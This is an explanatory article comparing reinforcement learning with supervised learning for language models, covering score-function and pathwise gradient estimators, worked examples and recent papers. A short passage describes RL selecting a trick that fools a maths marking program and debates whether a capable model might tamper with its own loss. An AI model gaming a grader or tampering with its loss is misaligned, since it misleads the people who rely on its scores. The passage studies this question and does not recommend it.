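# Whether reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning only in sample efficiency

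## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the claim that only efficiency separates them

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of training a neural network. In supervised learning, a trainer supplies the right answer and adjusts the network to give that answer a higher probability. In RL, the network produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the trainer adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models commonly use both, first supervised learning on human text and then RL. Textbooks present the two as separate branches of machine learning. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, think the separation is shallow. In their view, RL follows the same kind of gradient as supervised learning, but with more noise, so it needs more samples to reach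 the same result.

The claim that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning only in sample efficiency has no standard statement. People argue it piecemeal in comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites for alignment research. Papers on language-model training also contain versions of it, which differ in important ways.

### How each kind of training works

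A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, or a probability distribution over actions in each situation. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x).

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The model receives the first five words and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The trainer computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next word in the text. The loss here is 1.61; if the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, it would have been 0.11. The trainer lowers the loss by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each parameter,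 the trainer uses calculus to find the slope, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more text. To raise a score instead, the trainer follows the same procedure but moves the parameters in the direction that increases the score.

In RL, a model might be given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" It writes out some working and ends with a number. A program compares that number with the correct answer, 408, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the model what working to write. The whole attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an episode. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same loop with a reward model, a second network that scores each answer in place of a person. Both cases fit the textbook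 definition of RL as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which Alex Turner quotes in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets the two objectives side by side for language models. In words and symbols they are:

- Supervised learning: maximise the average of log π(y* | x) over supplied pairs of a prompt x and an answer y*.
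- RL: maximise the average of the reward R(x, y) over answers y that the policy itself generates.

Supervised learning usually averages over a fixed set of examples, known as offline data. RL for language models usually averages over on-policy data, which the current version of the model produces, so the examples change whenever the model does. An archive of a model's old outputs is also offline data.

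KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy. For two distributions p and q over the same answers, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. The order matters. If a model starts by giving two answers equal probability and ends by giving them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(new‖old) is 0.37 and KL(old‖new) is 0.51. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so trainers estimate the divergence. They sample text from the policy, compute its log-probability under the current model and under the starting model, and subtract the second from the first, as shown in code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. Many RL set-ups then subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting far from where it began.

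### The strong claim

In its strong form, the claim is that both methods climb an average score and that RL merely estimates the slope with more noise.

The claim is exactly right in a simple case. Suppose the score is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and only one string of text counts as correct. A trainer who has that string can compute the slope of the score directly. A trainer who has only a marking program must sample many answers from the model and estimate the slope from their scores. This estimate approaches the exact slope as the number of samples grows, but it can be far off when there are few. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time, and the simplest estimate of the slope will then be zero. Supervised learning is also noisy, because each step uses a random batch of training examples, but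 RL adds noise from the model's own sampling.

Research papers generalise the simple case. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats supervised and RL methods as optimising a common objective and attributes their differences to the components of the gradient estimate. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewrites supervised training as a policy gradient, the kind of update RL uses, with the same full credit given to every supplied answer regardless of how well the model already handles the question.

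But these papers discuss bias as well as variance, and bias is a problem for the strong claim. Variance is the scatter of an estimate around its average, and bias is an error in the average itself. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, describe supervised fine-tuning as low in variance and high in bias, and RL as the reverse. More samples reduce variance but not bias, and a biased gradient can lead training to a different solution. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the two methods differ in more than efficiency.

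*Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (2026) makes larger concessions than the other essays. It accepts two differences between the methods, and neither is about sample efficiency. The essay starts by turning the reward into a target distribution, in which each answer has a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). The temperature τ sets how sharply the target favours the best answers. Supervised learning then minimises KL(data‖policy), while RL, with an extra term that favours spreading out the policy's probability, minimises KL(policy‖target). The two methods therefore draw samples from different distributions and use the KL divergence in opposite directions. The supervised direction penalises a model for missing any answer that appears in the data. The RL direction penalises it for putting probability where the target has little, which tends to concentrate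 the policy on a few high-reward answers.

The identity also requires the KL penalty, since, as the essay says, expected reward alone is not a KL divergence. The essay adds that almost every RL method that works at scale includes this penalty. But Lambert reports that KL penalties became less common as developers moved to training on checkable answers, and that many implementations for reasoning models switch them off entirely. The argument for a shared objective therefore looks weakest for the maths training described above.

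In the forum threads, people often argue by converting one method into the other. If the actions are tokens and the reward is the negative of the prediction loss, RL reproduces next-word training. In the other direction, a second model can be trained to imitate a policy learned with RL, and people ask why the imitator would be any safer than the original. That is a good question, but conversion alone proves little. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) defends a view similar to the strong claim, that supervised learning underlies most of modern AI and that systems differ mainly in the work needed to produce feedback. But Rothschild calls the mere possibility of recasting a problem as supervised "a weak and uninformative claim", because almost any learning problem can be recast this way. The comparison depends on whether the recast version is feasible and on what it leaves out.

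### Two rival accounts

On one rival account, supervised learning and RL differ in who produces the training data. AIhub's *reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) takes this view. The learning step may be ordinary supervised learning, but in RL the data improve along with the policy. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two "complementary but fundamentally different paradigms" and says that learning on-policy appears crucial for the best performance.

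The most striking evidence for this account comes from *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). The experimenters saved every answer, correct or incorrect, that a model produced during an RL run on maths problems. Using no rewards, they then trained the original model to imitate those answers, making one update per batch in the order the RL run had generated them. On four benchmarks, the imitating model closely tracked the RL run's learning curve, both for single attempts and for the chance of at least one success in sixteen. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, the method also recovered the final results of two other common RL algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

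Imitating wrong answers along with right ones can help because the answers came from a model that was improving during the RL run. The first batch came from the same model the student starts as, so imitating it changes nothing on average. The RL run then updated its model, so the second batch came from a slightly better policy, and imitating it moves the student towards that policy. Each later batch moves the student a little further. The rewards had already shaped the sequence of policies that generated the archive. Supervised learning was enough to learn the improvement from the archive, but it could not have produced the archive without something to steer the data.

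Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a model cannot create new information by sampling from itself, and that passing human preferences through a reward model can only lose information. The data account therefore has to explain why on-policy data help at all. Of the explanations Swamy and colleagues test, they find most support for the idea that, where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, a model can learn a judge from preference data and then use it to narrow the search for a policy. If so, on-policy data help because the learned judge scores them.

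On the other rival account, training on reward is different in kind because it selects for whatever earns reward. If 5% of the maths solutions in a training set use a trick that fools the marking program, a supervised model that fits the data perfectly will use the trick 5% of the time. If the model is instead trained with RL and the trick earns slightly more on average than honest work, the policy with the highest expected reward will use it every time. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay in favour of aligning models without RL, describes RL as inherently adversarial because the learner seeks good ratings while the rater tries to make sure that only the desired behaviour gets them.

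Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that supervised training is safer because it simply compares an output with an independently produced label, which leaves nothing for the model to exploit. Turner objected in the comments that a physical computer calculates the loss, and that a capable system might tamper with it. Dai later narrowed the claim, arguing that a supervised loss is usually simpler and harder to hack than a reward, and that supervised learning cannot stumble on a hack by trial and error because it does not explore. Dai's narrower position still allowed that a model that had come to care about its loss for other reasons could try to tamper with it.

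### Four questions inside one word

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "RL" for several properties at once. In a thread under the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, participants discussed OpenAI's model text-davinci-002, which had apparently been made by supervised fine-tuning on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. One participant called this a type of RL. Another found the usage odd because such training does not assign credit over time, and later concluded that it would be better to ask about the properties separately than to settle which combination should be called RL.

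Four questions cover most of what is in dispute. Is the objective the likelihood of given answers, expected reward, or something else? Who produced the data? Does the trainer calculate the gradient directly or estimate it from scored samples? How does credit for a late reward reach the earlier steps that led to it?

| Training method | Objective | Source of data | Gradient | Credit over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
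| Next-word training on human text | Likelihood of the supplied word | People; offline | Direct, for each example | Each word is its own target |
| Fine-tuning on a model's top-rated answers | Likelihood of the answers kept | A model; on-policy if refreshed after each update | Direct, for each answer kept | Equal for every token in an answer |
| REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, on marked maths answers | Expected reward | The current policy | Estimate from scored samples | One score for the whole answer |
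| Q-learning | Accurate predictions of future reward | Any source, including offline | Direct, for each prediction | Passes back from later states to earlier ones |

Q-learning is hard to describe with a single label. It trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action. AIhub explains that training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and a target, which is the immediate reward plus the best prediction for the next state. This is close to ordinary supervised regression, and it doesn't need on-policy data. Yet the objector in the thread named Q-learning as a central example of RL because of how it assigns credit.

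In an example from the same thread, a model has completed three episodes: one went from A to B and then to a poor result, one went from A straight to a middling result, and one started at B and reached an excellent result. Q-learning can combine these episodes and infer that the best plan from A goes through B to the excellent result, although no episode followed that route. REINFORCE strengthens the steps of episodes that scored well, so it has to follow the full route by chance before it can learn the plan.

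The strong claim mainly answers the question about gradients, and it can be entirely correct there without answering the other three. The data account and the selection account are compatible with each other, since a reward can select among behaviours only if the model produces them.

### Why alignment researchers care

A common proposal in alignment is to use less RL, or none. This can improve safety only if RL differs from supervised learning in more than sample efficiency. If it doesn't, replacing RL with supervised learning changes how many samples training needs but not the resulting behaviour.

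If the source of the data matters most, developers should pay more attention to where the examples came from than to the name of the algorithm. The replay experiment suggests that a company could train a model purely by imitation on another model's RL archive, truthfully describe it as the product of supervised learning, and get much the same performance as the RL run, quite possibly with the same unwanted behaviors.

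Cutting RL improves safety only if selection by reward is itself the danger, because otherwise supervised training would put back whatever was removed. Even if reward selection is the danger, a developer who gives up RL may need a more capable underlying model to do the same work, and if risk grows with capability, that could cancel some or all of the gain.

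## Two ways to estimate a gradient through random choices

Under the strong claim, RL is a noisier way to find a slope. How noisy it is depends on which of two main methods the trainer uses to estimate that slope. In both, a model with parameters θ produces a random output x with probability p(x; θ), and the output earns a reward f(x). The trainer wants to know how the average reward would change if θ moved a little. Averaging the rewards of sampled outputs estimates the current average reward but not its slope, because moving θ changes how likely the model is to produce each output.

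The problem also arises outside RL, in the study of queues and in finance, where traders need to know how an option's expected payoff depends on today's share price (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*).

### The score-function estimator

The average reward is

J(θ) = ∫ p(x; θ) f(x) dx,

with a sum in place of the integral if the outputs are discrete. Only p depends on θ, so the slope is

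∇J = ∫ f(x) ∇p(x; θ) dx,

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each parameter. A trainer cannot estimate this integral by sampling from ∇p, which is not a probability distribution: it takes negative values and adds up to zero. The rule for differentiating a logarithm solves the problem. It gives ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this into the integral gives

∇J = ∫ p(x; θ) f(x) ∇log p(x; θ) dx = the average of f(x) ∇log p(x; θ) over the model's own outputs.

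The trainer can estimate this average from sampled outputs. For each output, the trainer works out which change in the parameters would make it more likely, written ∇log p, and multiplies that change by the reward. The trainer then averages the results. Statisticians call ∇log p the "score" (which is unrelated to the reward), so this method, which REINFORCE uses, is called the score-function estimator.

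The method needs only the value of the reward, which can be a person's rating or a right-or-wrong score from a program. The model's probabilities must vary smoothly with θ, and a small change in θ must not make new outputs possible. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the second condition with an x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, and a reward equal to x. The average reward is θ/2, so its true slope is ½. The score-function formula gives −½ because it accounts for the falling density inside the interval but not for the new outputs at the edge. A language model gives every token some probability, so it meets the second condition as long as the trainer samples from its full distribution.

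### The pathwise estimator

The pathwise estimator starts by separating the randomness from the parameters. It writes the output as x = g(θ, ε), where the noise ε comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on θ. If x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, then x = θ + ε, with ε normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average reward is now an average over ε, and the slope can move inside it:

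∇J = the average of f′(x) ∂g/∂θ over the noise.

The trainer holds the noise fixed and works out how a change in θ would change the output, and how that change in the output would change the reward. This requires f′, the slope of the reward, and an output that varies smoothly with θ.

Most environments provide no such slope, but a trainer can learn a substitute. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) train a critic, a network that predicts future reward, and differentiate its prediction with respect to the action. The gradient is biased wherever the critic is wrong. The method was competitive with tuned score-function methods on more than 30 simulated robot tasks, with the same settings for all of them. It is plainly RL, so RL cannot be defined by its use of the score-function estimator.

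### A worked example

Let x be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and let the reward be x². The average reward is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ, which is 2 at θ = 1.

For this distribution ∇log p = x − θ = ε. At θ = 1, one sample of the score-function estimate is therefore

x²(x − 1) = (1 + ε)² ε = ε + 2ε² + ε³.

The odd powers of ε average to zero, while ε², ε⁴ and ε⁶ average 1, 3 and 15. The estimate therefore has the correct mean of 2, and its square has a mean of 34, so its variance is 34 − 4 = 30.

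The pathwise estimate is the slope of x², which is 2x = 2 + 2ε. Its mean is also 2, but its variance is only 4. Averaging N samples divides each variance by N, so the score-function estimator needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same precision.

The gap widens quickly as θ moves away from zero. The score-function variance is θ⁴ + 14θ² + 15, while the pathwise variance stays at 4, so at θ = 10 the ratio is about 2,850. Much of the extra variance comes from multiplying by the whole reward, which is around 100 at θ = 10 whether x lands above or below θ. Subtracting a baseline removes a good deal of it.

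So far the example fits the strong claim, because both estimates of the gradient are unbiased and they differ only in how many samples they need. But a small change to the reward can reverse which estimate needs fewer samples. Adding a ripple makes the reward x² + 0.1 sin(100x). The ripple never changes the reward by more than 0.1, and it averages out almost perfectly, so the true gradient at θ = 1 is still almost exactly 2. The score-function variance stays at about 30, but the pathwise variance rises from 4 to about 54 because the ripple's slope swings between −10 and 10.

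Mohamed and colleagues found the same reversal with cosine and exponential rewards, and concluded that no ranking of the estimators always holds. According to their survey, the steepest slope of the reward limits the pathwise variance, and that limit does not grow with the number of parameters. The score-function variance tends to grow with the number of random choices, because the estimator multiplies every parameter's term by the whole reward, including parts that the parameter cannot affect. If the reward is a sum of D such parts, the variance can grow as D².

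### How pathwise gradients fail

Long simulations naturally produce something similar to this artificial ripple. In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) studied a standard control task in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. They moved the policy's parameters along a line and measured the pathwise gradient as they went. The estimate was reliable at one end, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, where they calculated that an accurate estimate would take some 400 million simulated runs. Their versions of the score-function estimator gave accurate gradients with a few hundred runs.

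The explanation is chaos, which here means that tiny differences early in a run grow into large ones later. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to the chain rule. To find how an early action affects a late reward, the trainer multiplies the sensitivities of the steps in between. If each step magnifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, a hundred steps magnify it nearly 14,000 times. Metz and colleagues found that the variance of the pathwise gradient for a simulated four-legged robot grew exponentially with the length of the run, even though the average reward looked smooth. The score-function estimator avoids the long product because it uses only the final reward.

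Neither estimator did better on every task, even in the experiments by Parmas and colleagues. With moderate noise and one of their two cost functions, training on the cart task succeeded in 96% of runs with the score-function estimator and 74% with the pathwise estimator. On the unicycle-balancing task, the success rates were 47% with the score-function estimator and 80% with the pathwise estimator. Combining the two, with more weight on whichever estimate had the lower variance, did better than either alone, succeeding in 99% of runs on the cart task and 94% on the unicycle task.

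Discontinuity causes a different failure, which more samples do not fix. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step function as its basic example. Let x again be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and let the reward be 1 if x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Raising θ increases the expected reward, and at θ = 0 the true gradient is about 0.4. But the step is flat on both sides, so the slope is zero at every sampled point. The pathwise estimate is therefore always zero, which is wrong even though it has no variance. The score-function estimate is noisy but correct on average. Marking a maths answer right or wrong also produces a step-shaped reward.

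Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator unbiased again, but this may not help in practice. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 once in a thousand samples and zero otherwise. Its true average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples will contain only zeros about 90% of the time, and the measured gradient and its measured variance will then both be zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is a particular problem for methods that combine the two estimators by their measured variance, because they will give the most weight to the pathwise estimate where it is most misleading. In some of their tasks, which involved simulated collisions, the two estimators led to different solutions as well as different speeds of learning.

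Later work suggests that this bias matters less than it first seemed to, at least for robot control. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the 2022 experiments and confirmed several of the failures. In a simulated tennis task, the pathwise estimator stalled while methods that could fall back on the score function kept improving. But they found that variance, rather than the bias they had expected, caused the problem in one test with very stiff collisions.

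They then tried three more standard control tasks, making contact with the ground 10 to 50 times stiffer than usual in the two that involve walking or hopping. Weighting the estimators by their variance at each time step was enough, and a method that also checked for bias did no better. The score-function estimator alone beat the pathwise estimator alone in the hopping task but did worse in the cart task. The 2018 and 2022 warnings therefore describe real ways that gradient estimation can go wrong, but they are weaker as predictions of what usually happens.

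### Why text generation normally uses the score function

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list. If the trainer holds the random noise fixed and changes a parameter slightly, the model will almost always choose the same token, and very occasionally jump to a different one. The slope of the chosen token with respect to the parameter is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with the step function. The marking program adds a second jump, since its score goes straight from 0 to 1.

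The score-function estimator has no difficulty with either jump. The token jumps, but its probability changes smoothly. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so for one sampled answer y to prompt x, with reward R, the estimate is

R × the sum of ∇log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the tokens of y.

When the model works out 17 × 24 and gets 408, this update makes every token of the working more likely, including any that were irrelevant or mistaken.

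Trainers who want a pathwise gradient have to make the choice of token continuous, and the best-known way to do this is Gumbel-softmax. It builds on a method of sampling from the model that adds random Gumbel noise to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. Gumbel-softmax replaces that one token with a weighted blend of all the tokens, which changes smoothly as the parameters change.

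The gradient is then exact for a model that outputs blends of tokens, but the real model outputs single tokens. Suppose a learned reward model gives 0 to each of two tokens and 1 to a half-and-half blend. The true gradient is zero because either token gets a reward of 0, but the relaxed gradient still pushes the policy towards an even mixture. Trainers can reduce this bias by making the blend closer to a single token, but the blend then switches more abruptly between tokens, which raises the variance.

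In *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators for Discrete Action Spaces*, Levy and Ermon (2018) made a related tradeoff. They replaced the state that follows an action with the average of the states that could follow, which let them differentiate through the simulation. Their method needed 1.7 to 25 times fewer samples on four small control tasks. Their proof that the gradient is unbiased applies to the averaged problem, and they bound how far that problem is from the original only under further assumptions.

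### The argument that attention carries a pathwise signal

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that RL on language models already contains something close to a pathwise gradient. They start from a puzzle about GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage based on how its reward compares with the others'. GRPO has no critic and usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Classical theory suggests that this should work badly on long answers, where only a few steps may decide the result, but it works well in practice.

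They first replace the language model with a continuous version. Each action is the policy's output plus noise from a fixed distribution, and both the next state and the reward change smoothly with the action. Under these assumptions, the score-function and pathwise gradients agree on average. The pathwise calculation works backwards through an episode to find how much the future reward would change if the state at each step moved slightly. The average of this quantity is the value gradient, the slope of expected future reward with respect to the state. A trainer could in principle get this information without training a critic.

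In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, one position in the text can influence the next through the sampled token or through attention, the mechanism by which the network uses its internal states at earlier positions to compute later ones. Sampling blocks the gradient through the token, but attention is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, passes through it. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part of the gradient by C√(H / log V), where H is the entropy of the model's choice at that step (a measure of how uncertain the choice is), V is the number of possible tokens, and C depends on the network. Because the bound shrinks with entropy, little is missing when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

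The bound is weaker than it looks. Because it scales with the square root of the entropy, it is still 10% of C when the entropy is 1% of its maximum, and the errors accumulate over a long answer. The bound is also weakest where the model's entropy is highest, which is probably where a different choice would most affect the reward.

The mathematics has a more basic problem. The paper describes the attention route as a link between the network's final-layer states at successive positions, but no such link exists. In the paper's own description of a transformer, each layer takes as input the states of the layer below, so a final-layer state is used only to predict the next token. Earlier layers do have these links, and the argument would have to be restated for them.

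Even then, the signal that passes through attention is the gradient of the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, multiplied by the advantage. It can show how an earlier state made those tokens more or less likely, but not how different tokens would have changed the reward. A pathwise gradient would add that information, but a right-or-wrong reward has no useful gradient to supply it.

The experiments are inconclusive. Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and trained each with GRPO to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from its prompt. The reward was the probability the model gave to the correct label, chosen because its slope can be computed exactly. A measure based on the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from RL, which is some evidence that the measure can identify promising checkpoints. But the answer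 is a single label, so the task hardly tests whether credit travels through a long chain of sampled tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues call the set-up partly toy-like.

### Supervised learning is not the pathwise estimator

Supervised learning on text usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss from the "Paris" example. Each step follows ∇log π(y* | x) for the supplied answer y*. The score-function estimator uses the same quantity, except that it weights it by the reward instead of by one and samples the answer from the model instead of taking it from the data. No gradient passes through the choice of y* in supervised learning, because the model did not choose it. It is therefore wrong to equate supervised learning with the precise pathwise method and RL with the noisy score-function method.

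The ratio of 7.5 in the worked example therefore does not measure how much less efficient RL is than supervised learning. The attention argument does not distinguish the two either, because if every advantage equals one and the answers come from a dataset, the calculation is ordinary supervised backpropagation, with the same routes through attention.

However, if a model samples answers from itself and gives them all a weight of one, the average update is zero. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the average of ∇log π over the model's own answers is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. This is why the imitating model learned nothing on average from the first batch of the RL archive. A model can learn from its own answers only if their weights differ, or if the answers came from a different version of the model.

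In the "Paris" example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. One parameter sets the raw score for "Paris", before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of log π("Paris") with respect to this parameter is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the supervised gradient is 0.8 every time the example comes up. If an RL trainer rewards "Paris" with 1 and everything else with 0, the gradient estimate is 0.8 for a fifth of the samples and zero for the rest, so its average approaches 0.16 as the number of samples grows. The two gradients point the same way, but taking more samples won't make them equal.

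## What still differs when the gradient has no noise

Even when averaged over unlimited samples, the RL gradient can differ from the supervised gradient, so RL is not just a noisier version of supervised learning. Small examples show this because a few lines of algebra give both averages. In the "Paris" example, the average was 0.16 for RL and 0.8 for supervised learning, a difference only in size. With several prompts or several correct answers, the averages can also differ in direction.

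### One correct answer

Suppose a prompt has only one correct answer, and let p be the pass rate, the probability that the model gives that answer. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, the expected reward is p and its gradient is ∇p. Supervised training on the correct answer instead maximises log p, whose gradient is ∇p/p.

Dividing by p changes which prompts get the largest gradients. RL maximizes p, and supervised training maximizes log p. Their gradients with respect to the correct answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) are p(1 − p) and 1 − p. On a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the RL gradient is 0.0099 and the supervised gradient is 0.99. On an easier prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.5. The RL gradient is about 25 times larger on the easier prompt, while the supervised gradient is about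 twice as large on the harder one.

If these prompts shared no parameters, a different step size for each would remove the difference. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the weight each method gives a prompt can determine which way a parameter moves. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, which raises the correct answer's logit on the easier prompt and lowers it by the same amount on the harder one. The RL slope is 0.25 − 0.0099, so RL raises the parameter. The supervised slope is 0.5 − 0.99, so supervised training lowers it. With further training, RL moves the two pass rates towards 100% and 0%, while supervised training stops when both are about 9%. RL ends with the higher average accuracy, but its model almost never solves the harder prompt.

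This example assumes a model that cannot do well on both prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular RL algorithms maximise some increasing function of the pass rate, and point out that a flexible enough model has the same optimum for all of them, which is to give correct answers a total probability of 1. They compare choosing between these functions to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, which give similar results with enough data. Their argument limits the long-run effect of the 1/p factor, but it applies less to a real training run, which stops after a fixed number of steps with many prompts unsolved.

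### Several correct answers

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and one wrong answer with a probability of 0.6. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is 0.4. The RL gradient on each logit is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the expected reward. The supervised gradient is the answer's share of the training data minus its current probability.

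| Training signal | First correct answer (0.3) | Second correct answer (0.1) | Wrong answer (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Labels split evenly between the correct answers | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| The model's own correct answers, used as labels | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.6 |

RL pushes the first correct answer up three times as hard as the second, because the model produces it three times as often. Supervised learning on evenly split labels pushes the second answer up harder, because the model's probability for it is further below its share of the data. The last row uses the ordinary supervised loss on answers the model wrote itself, 75% of which are the first answer. Its update is exactly 2.5 times the RL update, where 2.5 is one divided by the expected reward of 0.4.

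In this example, replacing outside labels with the model's own correct answers changes the direction of the update. If the answers stay the same, switching from expected reward to likelihood changes only the update's length, which still matters when there are many prompts because it sets how much each prompt contributes.

Developers often train a model on its own correct answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes three such methods, STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward. Removing the wrong answers makes training on saved data more stable, because a trainer who penalises a saved wrong answer can keep lowering its log-probability without limit. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes a version in which the trainer samples answers once, gives correct ones a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, and trains on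 the weighted answers. If the trainer divides the summed gradient by the total number of samples, the first update equals the RL gradient, ∇p, on average. Dividing by the number of correct answers for each prompt gives ∇p/p instead.

The methods diverge after the first step. In the example above, a model that fits a fixed file of its own correct answers ends at 75% and 25%, and one that fits the evenly split labels ends at 50% each. RL keeps drawing new samples from a model that increasingly favours the first answer. If each answer's logit is a separate parameter and the trainer follows the exact gradient until accuracy reaches 99%, the first answer has a probability of 95% and the second 4%. Their ratio has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1. Every split between the two correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the drift comes from the path that gradient ascent takes, not from the objective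 or from noise.

Refreshing the file of correct answers after every update would produce the same drift, because the updates would again point in the RL direction. Sampling can also reproduce ordinary supervised learning. Davis and Recht note that a trainer could draw answers until one matches the label and then train on it, which gives exactly the supervised gradient, though they add that this isn't very practical. With labels, a trainer can also teach the model an answer it almost never writes, without waiting for that answer to appear in a sample.

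### Building the 1/p weight into RL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces an RL algorithm, MaxRL, that approximates the supervised weighting. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π over the correct answers and divides by the number of attempts. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers instead, and makes no update when no answer is correct.

The average of ∇log π over a model's correct answers is exactly ∇p/p. With N attempts, MaxRL has at least one correct answer to average with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so its average gradient is

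(1 − (1 − p)^N) × ∇p/p.

With one attempt, the gradient MaxRL estimates is ∇p, the ordinary RL gradient, where p is the pass rate. With many attempts, it approaches ∇p/p. Extra attempts therefore change the gradient MaxRL estimates and also make the estimate more precise, while in REINFORCE they only improve precision. At a pass rate of 0.01, eight attempts multiply ∇p by 7.7, and 1,024 attempts multiply it by almost exactly 100.

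The same result can be stated in terms of pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. The supervised gradient equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on, whereas the ordinary RL gradient is only the first term.

Davis and Recht calculate that GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, has a different objective. In an idealised form, it maximises the arcsine of √p, and so multiplies ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table below gives the average gradient on the correct answer's logit under each method.

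| Method | Pass rate 0.01 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO, idealised | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.099 |
| MaxRL with 16 attempts | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

*MaxRL* first tests its method on image classification, where exact supervised training is available for comparison. The model guessed the class of each image and earned 1 for a correct guess. REINFORCE made little progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL came closer to the supervised results as the number of guesses grew. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a similar failure of REINFORCE on the same dataset, with GRPO between REINFORCE and exact likelihood. These tests do not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of noise, because REINFORCE still relied on samples and correct guesses were rare.

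*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* better separates the effect of noise from the effect of the objective by training a small transformer on a million generated mazes. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that keeps the expected-reward objective, did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with four. If noise had been the main obstacle, RLOO should have had the advantage, since it used 32 times as many samples.

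The benefits extended to language models. On a fixed set of school maths problems, RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 harder maths problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it raised pass@k above both GRPO and the starting model. According to the workshop version of the paper, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's results over many attempts, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the correct ones.

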